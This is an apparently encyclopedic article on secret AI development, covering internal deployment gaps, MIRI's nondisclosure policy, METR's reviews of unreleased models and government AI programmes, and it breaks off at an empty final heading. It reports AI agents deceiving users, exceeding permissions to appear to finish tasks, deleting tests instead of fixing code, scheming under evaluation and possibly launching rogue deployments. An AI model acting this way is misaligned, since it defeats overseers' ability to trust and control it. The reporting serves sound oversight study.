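# Secret development of advanced AI and of AI safety solutions

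## What it means to develop AI in secret

A company, government or research group develops advanced AI in secret when it builds highly capable AI systems, or works out how to make them safe, while keeping some of the work from outsiders. Much of this secrecy is ordinary business practice, since most companies test products privately before selling them and prefer not to share their methods with competitors. AI is a special case because several leading companies say they intend to build systems generally smarter than people, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and because people outside those companies would share in the damage if such a system went wrong.

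A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, but a hospital that adapts another organisation's model to summarise patient notes is not.

*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a misaligned system asked to make a faulty program pass its tests might delete the tests instead of repairing the program, which would satisfy the wording of the request but not its purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to this problem around 2003, is concerned with much higher stakes. Its *Research* page describes the aim as building and deploying smarter-than-human AI without an extinction-level catastrophe.

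A *safety solution* is a method that makes advanced AI systems reliably safe. It could align a system or reliably contain one that nobody fully trusts. One example would be a training procedure that made a system always accept correction or shutdown, even when shutting down stopped it from finishing its task. MIRI's researchers call that property corrigibility and have written about how hard it is to specify. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a procedure that ensures corrigibility in a system more capable than its makers.

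*Internal deployment* is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it, before or instead of public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define it as making a system available exclusively to its developer. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that the system is already doing useful work, unlike a model still under construction. For example, engineers who use an unreleased model to write code for its successor have deployed it internally. The internal version can differ from anything on sale. Companies often keep "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change company code or start training runs. The *internal-public gap* is the difference, in time or capability, between a developer's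 best internal system and the best one outsiders can use.

A *race* is competition in which each developer gains by being first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. For example, two companies have finished models, and two more months of testing might expose a dangerous fault in either one. Each company expects the other to launch next week, so both skip the testing.

### What developers hide, from whom and for how long

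AI projects can be secret in different ways, depending on what their developers hide. They might hide the system's existence, its capabilities, the methods behind it, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training; anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model), or safety findings, such as a test in which the model deceived its operators. A developer can hide some of these without hiding the others. Companies routinely sell access to a model while keeping its weights and training methods private, and hardly anyone would call that a secret project. Hiding an alarming test result would be far more serious, even if the model were on sale to the public.

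Secrecy also varies by who is kept uninformed. A developer may withhold information from the public, the legislature, its rivals and outside researchers alike, or it may tell some of them and not others. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies share the capabilities, test results and safety measures of internal systems with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Under that arrangement, rival companies would learn nothing and voters would learn little.

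How long a system stays secret also matters. Kwon and Casper note that releasing a system leads to user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. None of this happens while the system stays inside the company, so outsiders know only what the company decides to tell them. A short delay before launch therefore matters much less than never releasing the system. Stix and colleagues think companies will probably use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in use.

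The following three types of case show how differently these details can combine. Including the second does not imply that any particular government runs such a programme.

| Case | What the developer hides | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial model in testing before launch | Its capabilities and early safety findings, sometimes its existence; often the weights and methods even after launch | The public, rivals and most outside researchers, though a few invited testers may have access | Some months for the model itself |
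| A classified state programme | Potentially everything, including its existence | The public, foreign governments and most of the legislature, though a few cleared members may know | Years or decades, often with no fixed end |
| An unpublished safety method | The method and the evidence that it works; the group may say openly that it is working on something | Everyone outside the group, or everyone except chosen recipients | Until the group thinks release is safe, which may be never |

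All three are *closed projects*, meaning that someone deliberately keeps their existence, capabilities or methods from outsiders. A laboratory that hasn't yet written up its results is not running a closed project for that reason alone. A *covert project* is a closed project whose existence is hidden, often in breach of a rule or an agreement. The state programme might be covert, but the commercial model usually isn't, since outsiders assume that a frontier developer is working on another model.

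### A hidden lead and a hidden solution

People who suspect secret AI work tend to conflate whether somebody is secretly ahead in capability with whether somebody has secretly solved alignment. Even if one of these were true, it would be little evidence for the other.

A developer can fairly easily confirm that it has a more capable system by giving the system a hard task and watching it succeed. Confirming that a system is aligned is much harder. A *scheming* system, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, would have good reason to behave well during tests. Tests of capabilities have a related limit. In a summary of its own research on testing, MIRI says that tests can show the least a system is capable of, but not the most. So a closed team could sincerely believe it had solved alignment and be mistaken, and it would have shut out many of the people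 who might have caught the mistake.

The motives for secrecy also differ. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which a company whose systems can do the work of AI researchers uses its lead to extend it. Such a company may profit from saying little and releasing less. A safety solution, by contrast, protects people only if whoever builds the most capable systems uses it, so keeping it secret for long makes sense mainly for a group that plans to build those systems itself or fears what others would do with the idea.

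The claim that a company has a hidden lead of a few months is also much more modest than the claim that it has a hidden solution to AI safety. A hidden lead requires only that the company finish a model and wait before releasing it. A hidden solution requires a scientific breakthrough, a correct judgement that it works, and silence from everybody who knows, so evidence of a hidden lead should not count as evidence of a hidden solution.

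The questions overlap in one respect, because an insight into how to align an AI system might also help someone build a more capable one. That possibility motivated the best-documented attempt to do alignment research in private.

### From forum arguments to company practice

The debate began in the early 2010s among people who had no advanced AI to hide. Contributors to LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI risk, were arguing over whether a project to build AGI should work in the open. The question had some practical relevance because MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was considering hosting a team to develop "Friendly AI", the period's name for aligned AI. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* described eventually hosting such a team as a key part of MIRI's strategy, but it also said that this might turn out to be the wrong path.

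*Self-improving AGI*, another post on the forum, described open discussion as harmless for the moment because outsiders took the idea for science fiction, but raised the concern that this would not last. A commenter on *The Need for Human Friendliness* expected extreme transparency to make government intervention more likely, since an attempt to build a friendly AI is also an attempt to build an extremely powerful weapon. Others on the forum answered that secrecy would leave fewer people to find mistakes in the code, that a handful of friends is harder to hold to account than a hundred strangers, and that donors would back away from a project that could show them nothing. *Snowdenizing UFAI* proposed that AI researchers pledge to fight unsafe projects from inside, if necessary by revealing the risks to the public. These discussions produced most of the arguments that people still use, but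 because the projects were imagined, they provided no evidence about which arguments were right.

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of the organisation's research would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. The research was a programme, begun in 2017, to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than the methods behind today's systems.

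Soares's main reason, among several, was that alignment research could also advance AI capabilities. He thought a theory of alignment might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks an upper and a lower bound on each number so that the user knows how large the error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a theory of this kind would be safe to publish widely. Or it might resemble probability theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of the machine learning that can. Publishing a theory like that could speed up dangerous work as well as safe work. Soares did not think anyone could tell in advance which kind a given insight would be, so he favoured a delay, possibly a very long one. He granted that the danger shrinks if AGI is close, because new theory would have little time to influence how people build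 it, but he was unwilling to bet on that.

His other reasons were about how researchers think. MIRI's staff reported that they flinched away from ideas that might be dangerous to share, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he thought few of them got much from half-formed work. He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less criticism from other scientists, be less useful to researchers elsewhere, and give donors less to judge it by. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but still predicted that secrecy would significantly speed up MIRI's work overall. The evidence for that prediction was thin, since it rested on how researchers, himself included, said they felt when working in private.

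In Axios's *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, cautiously welcomed the group's decision to go silent because it would generate data on the effects of doing so. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future.

The limited evidence available does not favour MIRI's secrecy policy. In 2018 Soares wrote of the new programme that "none of us expect this research to die soon". By December 2019 MIRI said it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares said that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not say whether the cause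 was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

The secrecy continued for a while after the project ended. In 2020, MIRI still kept most of its other research nondisclosed by default, and it warned that the work it did publish was unrepresentative of the whole. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, later explained in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because technical solutions no longer looked likely to arrive in time. MIRI now calls alignment research "a fairly small part" of its activities.

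One of the problems that Soares predicted was still occurring years later. In the comments under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader objected that MIRI withheld most of its work and was asking the public to fund it without seeing that work. A MIRI employee replied that people overstate how much the organisation held back for fear of speeding up AI, and that it had other reasons for not publishing complete lists of its output. He also thought that a large research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

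At MIRI, capable people with money and strong motivation worked on alignment in private for years and, by their own account, did not find a solution. This one case is not enough to conclude that secrecy caused the failure, because nobody has solved the problem in public either and there is no open version of the programme to compare it with. MIRI described the failed approach only in outline, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether earlier criticism would have rescued it or ended it sooner.

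Others doubted that secrecy was possible. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) worried that organisations are bad at keeping software secret for long. Smaller teams were at the time reproducing the leaders' results with far fewer resources, and a secretive developer would struggle to recruit. If safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, such leaks could let a great many people build unsafe AGI before anyone had built a safe version.

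In 2025 the concern became that frontier developers would use their strongest systems privately, with few outsiders in a position to object. The forum writers had earlier imagined a small, well-meaning group hiding its work from reckless outsiders. Stix and colleagues set out the new argument at length in April of that year, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay against training AGI in secret. The concern shifted because AI systems had begun to do some of the work of AI companies. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later set a target of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has met this target.

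Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies would run internal systems with minimal scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence in either direction. Nine months later, Kwon and Casper found regulators similarly unable to determine independently which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them.

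## What AI companies keep from the public

Outsiders know little about internal AI systems partly because companies build and test models before releasing them. Staff often start using a model while the tests are still running. A frontier developer will therefore have a better model than its best public one for at least part of the year, even if it does not want to hide anything. The company's choices affect how long this lasts and how much better the internal model is.

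### From training to release

Training a large language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and computer code. For a frontier model, this can take many thousands of chips and last weeks or months. Engineers save and test copies of the weights during the run, so they have some idea of the model's abilities well before it ends. Outsiders may notice a new data centre or a large order for chips, but they can't tell from either what a particular run is producing.

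In the next stage, post-training, developers give the model tasks with checkable answers, such as repairing a program, and reinforce the behaviour that led to success. They also train it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Companies leave out most of the refusal training for the helpful-only models they keep for themselves.

The company then lets its own staff use the model. It usually doesn't announce this, and outsiders learn the date long afterwards, if at all. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, obtained such dates from Anthropic in 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that these dates are useful because a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

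An internal system can have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than one the company sells. Stix and colleagues point out that it can also differ in who uses it and for what. A few people, or other AI systems, may have privileged access to it, and the company can apply it to its most valuable work, above all AI research, where skilled researchers are the scarcest resource.

Stix and colleagues are most concerned about two dangers that follow from these differences. If a company unknowingly set a scheming system to work on AI research, the system could gather access and computing resources without anyone noticing. Alternatively, the system might do what the company wanted and give it so much economic and political power that democratic institutions could no longer keep the company in check. Stix and colleagues offer these scenarios as reasons to prepare. They would like companies to write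 a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results, before internal use begins. Companies normally publish one only when they release the model.

Before a release, the company runs further tests and may invite outside testers, who are usually bound to confidentiality. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, argues that these tests come too late to be the main protection. Crash tests work well for cars because most of the danger is to the people who buy and use them. An AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because an outsider might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue a goal nobody intended. Switching the model off would prevent misuse by employees, but thieves could still take the weights while the company stored them.

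After a model's release, customers can learn a great deal about what it does, but they still don't know how the company made it. They also can't use it on anything like the company's scale. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that companies have something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. The figure is very rough, but it means that a company can have a large practical advantage even on the day it releases its best model.

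### Why companies hold things back

Anthropic removed much of the evidence from a METR report on how fast the company was improving its models. In November 2026, just after METR published the report, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

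McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions, trade secrecy and the fear of speeding up rivals. Either reason would lead a company to remove much the same material, so it is hard for an outsider to tell how much each one mattered. A company that cared only about profit would probably have made the same redactions, and it could have offered the same safety argument for them. The redactions are therefore poor evidence that the safety argument is sincere, though they don't show that it is insincere.

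Competition can also give a company a reason to keep the model itself off the market, because rivals can buy access and study what the model does. This incentive is plausible, but frontier developers were still releasing models frequently in 2026, so it has not yet outweighed the income and attention that a launch brings.

Preventing misuse is a more straightforward reason for secrecy. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and a company may want to give the repairers a head start. Secrecy can also make theft less likely. METR acknowledges that hiding a model's existence or abilities provides some "security through obscurity", since thieves are less likely to go after something they have never heard of. This protection is weak because it fails as soon as somebody talks. METR's main advice is to secure the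 weights of existing models before developing more powerful ones.

There is less direct evidence about regulation and public reaction. If a law applies only to products on the market, a company can avoid it by keeping its product in-house. But this would be risky. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts and concluded that "deploy" could usually cover more than a public release.

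An alarming test result could bring public demands for a pause. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared, which gave it a reason to play down danger but also a reason to advertise how quickly its technology was improving. Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish a striking conclusion, so fear of publicity can't have been decisive in that case.

Some release delays have ordinary explanations. The model may be unfinished or too expensive to run for millions of customers, or a better one may be a few weeks away. To outsiders, these delays look the same as deliberate concealment.

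### Cases from 2024 to 2026

In 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose cybersecurity abilities had alarmed many people. This arrangement fell between secrecy and general release. The public knew that the model existed and could read Anthropic's test results, but only a limited group could use it, and most people had access only to weaker models.

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a system it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mathematicians could check much of the work without trusting OpenAI, although the company warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. A correct proof is good evidence that the system can produce one, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed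 or how much computing power the successful one took, so it is a poor guide to what the system can do routinely.

A week earlier, Reuters had relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was shelving the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Most critics of AI companies would want an unsafe model held back, but shelving a release mainly protects customers. If OpenAI's staff went on using the model for their own work, the dangers that METR described in January 2025 would remain, and a model that exceeds its authority is worrying to have inside a company's own systems.

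Safe Superintelligence planned from the beginning to sell nothing for years. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two partners in June 2024. They announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and Sutskever told Bloomberg that it would do nothing else until it had built one. If the company kept to this plan, the gap between its internal and public models would grow for as long as it made progress, because it would have no public model. By November 2025 Sutskever sounded less committed. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change if the work took a long time, and also because it was valuable to let the world see powerful AI.

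Google DeepMind has restricted the release of research as well as models. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that the company had made it harder to publish papers and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" work in generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers made public in 2017. Withholding research affects outsiders differently from withholding a model, because customers may notice nothing while researchers elsewhere spend months rediscovering a method or never learn that it failed.

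### What four companies showed METR

These cases became public because a company or a newspaper chose to publish something. METR tried a more systematic approach and asked several companies for access to whatever they were using internally at the time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

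The report is about AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It considered means (whether the agents could do it), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them).

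Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers. The companies also shared private information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly it was improving. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources. It wrote a private report for each company, and then a public version after the companies decided which of their non-public facts it could disclose. Because METR was assessing companies and not particular products, it could choose its own dates, and it hopes to repeat the exercise regularly without waiting for a launch.

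METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they often deceived people or went beyond what the user had allowed in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

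METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected these limits to weaken within months as the agents improved.

METR's report shows that outsiders can examine unreleased models, but it is less useful for measuring how far those models are ahead of public ones. METR's published summary doesn't estimate the gap in months, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The agents the report describes were also at least two months out of date when it came out.

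The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they still had considerable influence over it. A company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR noted these changes only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions.

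Perhaps the most important concession was that any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it was nervous about what METR was finding, readers would not know. There is no sign that this happened, but a company with something serious to hide could easily have left, so the findings about the four that stayed can't safely be generalized to the whole industry.

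Companies' own risk reports can leave larger gaps. In the spring of 2026, METR also examined Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions. Anthropic's report also covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it offered no assurance about Mythos Preview, the model people most wanted to know about.

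### How far ahead the internal models are

There are few estimates of how far AI companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed three to nine months. His guess is better informed than most because he had worked at OpenAI, but he had left the previous year.

Outsiders had some numbers for estimating how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the earlier trend. Anthropic rates its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score. The scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. At that rate, 5.8 points is roughly five months of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on LessWrong, similarly estimated that Anthropic had made at least half a year of normal progress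 in two months.

Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored lower than Mythos Preview and close to the old trend. At that point, one could reasonably have concluded that Mythos Preview was a fluke and that the underlying pace had not changed.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR received test scores for unreleased models and data about training and computing power, and it held about 15 interviews with key staff. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, so the assessment relied on Anthropic's evidence rather than independent tests.

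The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three unreleased systems, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. When METR published its report on 5 November, Model 2 had been complete but unreleased for more than three months. This is within Kokotajlo's range, but it is only a minimum for one model at one company. The completion date also doesn't show how much better Model 2 was than the models Anthropic was selling by then. Some systems never come out at all, and METR's list includes another unreleased model that dates from 2022.

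Including the newest internal models changed the estimated trend. A system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a public Anthropic model, had reported that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure was 1.9 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to data from unreleased models. thezvi argues that the public models alone were compatible with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace, and that the internal models rule this out. METR was more cautious, but it also found a lasting change more plausible after seeing the internal models. Outsiders had therefore lacked evidence about how fast AI was improving and how good it already was.

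The 1.9 figure is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and as Brinsa explains, this covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions produce figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase. Taking other evidence into account, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

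METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to indicate where this affected the conclusions. Readers can therefore see how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

Anthropic's public and private statements also differed. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below double. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was more than double. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators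 in the private report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible but more reassuring than the private text, and nobody outside the company could have known this without METR's access.

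### What a six-month gap means

A six-month gap matters more when AI is improving quickly. One common measure of a model's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's measurements, explains that METR originally found this length doubling every seven months and later found much faster growth from 2024 onwards. The post's headline figure is tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

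Suppose a company's best public model is always six months behind its best internal one. If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every four months, six months is one and a half doublings, so the internal model can manage tasks about 2.8 times as long. When the public model can manage tasks that take a person 10 hours, the internal model can manage tasks that take about 28 hours. With Kokotajlo's range of three to nine months, the internal model could manage tasks about 1.7 to 4.8 times as long.

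If internal AI systems did enough of the research to triple the speed of progress inside the company, the public model's six-month lag would contain 18 months of progress at the old rate, or four and a half doublings. The internal model could then manage tasks about 23 times as long as the public model could, roughly 226 hours, which is more than five weeks of full-time work. Someone who watched only release dates would not notice the change, because the lag would still be six months.

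The tripled pace is hypothetical. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. In November, METR estimated that the pace had about doubled, though a tripling was possible. The following table applies METR's range to the same six-month gap.

| Pace of progress inside the company | Doublings in six months | Internal model's advantage in task length |
|---|---|---|
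| Unchanged | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.95 | 3.9 times |
| Twice as fast | 3 | 8 times |
| Three times as fast (hypothetical) | 4.5 | 23 times |

The lower rows are less certain. METR estimated the growth of a test index, and the table assumes that growth in task length would speed up by the same factor. The four-month doubling time may already include some of the recent acceleration, in which case the table counts that part twice. A company that improves its models faster might also release them more often, which would shrink the gap.

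It is also disputed whether AI systems that complete longer tasks on tests can also complete longer tasks at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than a test with a clear right answer. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied. If Naam is right, an internal model with an eightfold lead on tests might give its owner a much smaller advantage in practice.

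METR and Naam could both be right, since METR's estimate is explicitly about well-specified tasks and Naam is writing about other tasks. They also relied on data from different companies. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because, he says, it has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

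## Whether governments run secret AI projects

As of December 2026, there was no public evidence that any government had secretly trained a frontier AI system. There was good evidence that governments were using companies' models on classified networks, and Reuters had described a secret Chinese effort to build the machines that make advanced chips. Several Americans had proposed a national project to build AGI.

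A secret project would be designed to leave little evidence, so the lack of public evidence does little to show that none exists. Looking for the money, chips and staff such a project would need is a better test.

### Open programmes with grand names

The American government has given dramatic names to some fairly ordinary AI programmes. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission and comparing it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The Department of Energy runs the mission, which aims to speed up scientific research. The department is connecting its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models so that researchers can use them together on problems such as fusion energy and new materials.

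The Genesis Mission relies heavily on companies. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nvidia and Oracle were to build Solstice, the largest AI computer the department had announced by then, with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk's company xAI already had that many chips, of an older type, in one data centre in 2024. The department's laboratories also design nuclear weapons, so some of the work may well be classified, but nothing public suggests that the Genesis Mission is a cover for building AGI.

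The "Super Intelligence Force" is a task force for coordinating federal work on AI, though it sounds more like a secret weapons programme. In September 2026 Trump said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). On 4 October he announced the task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes him, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not operate as a research laboratory.

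The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on AI risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. The task force is probably not directing the companies' research if it is still considering whether they should have to report breaches.

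The 120 days end in mid-February 2027. The latest public news of the task force is from 3 December, when it met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

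Everything public about the task force led by Clayton, the country's intelligence chief, concerns policy and coordination. One of its Democratic critics, Representative Lori Trahan, complained that it lacked a strategy authorised by Congress. A project to train frontier models would also need a large source of funding. It is still reasonable to be suspicious, since Clayton would be well placed to hide a project and the White House has released little detail about the task force.

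The Pentagon has also renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the "Super Intelligence Office". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* attributes the change to Trump's September order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and reports that the office's existing programmes continued under the new name. Given that order, when the office's head described its mission as harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence", he was not necessarily referring to a superintelligent system owned by the state, though the phrase could easily be read that way.

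### Company models on secret networks

The Pentagon uses AI in secret, but the models come from companies. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis for the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

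The government heavily redacted many of the pages. When Biddle's article appeared in September 2026, The Intercept had received a contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks but was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. The public therefore knows that this work exists and roughly what it is for, but not how well the tools work or exactly how they differ from the commercial versions.

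*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates". Like the companies' own helpful-only models, such a tool could do more than the public version without being more intelligent.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI systems on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them. It had refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon had made it the first American company to be designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*).

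The dispute showed how much the Pentagon depended on a private supplier. Staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered better than the alternatives. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, because that model might have fallen behind the frontier. He said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

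The Pentagon would have had less reason to fear losing Claude if it had a much better model of its own. Its fear is only moderate evidence that it had no such model, since officials might restrict one to a small group and still need ordinary tools for everyone else.

Ordinary government users also appear to have lagged behind the public in the AI they could use. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carries Reuters reporting, says that getting a new company's AI onto secret and top-secret networks used to take 18 months or longer. Newer suppliers said the Pentagon had cut this to less than three months. An official who paid for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it achieved as much as four hours on government systems, and blamed missing features such as the ability to build agents. This is one person's impression of an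 unclassified system, so it is not evidence about the most secret programmes.

### China's secret chip machine

The best-documented covert state effort related to AI is China's attempt to catch up with chipmaking technology that companies elsewhere already sell. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print the tiny patterns on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China.

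People familiar with the project, who did not want to be named, told Reuters that the team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names, and that it had finished the prototype in early 2025. The machine could generate the right kind of light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips.

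If the account is right, a state can keep a large technical project secret for years. But this project aims to produce the tools for making AI chips, so it is weak evidence about whether China has a hidden frontier model. A government that already had plenty of advanced chips would have less reason to run such a project, so it fits much better with China being behind than with China being secretly ahead. It doesn't prove that China is short of chips, because China may want independence from foreign suppliers as well as more computing power.

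### Proposals for a national AI project

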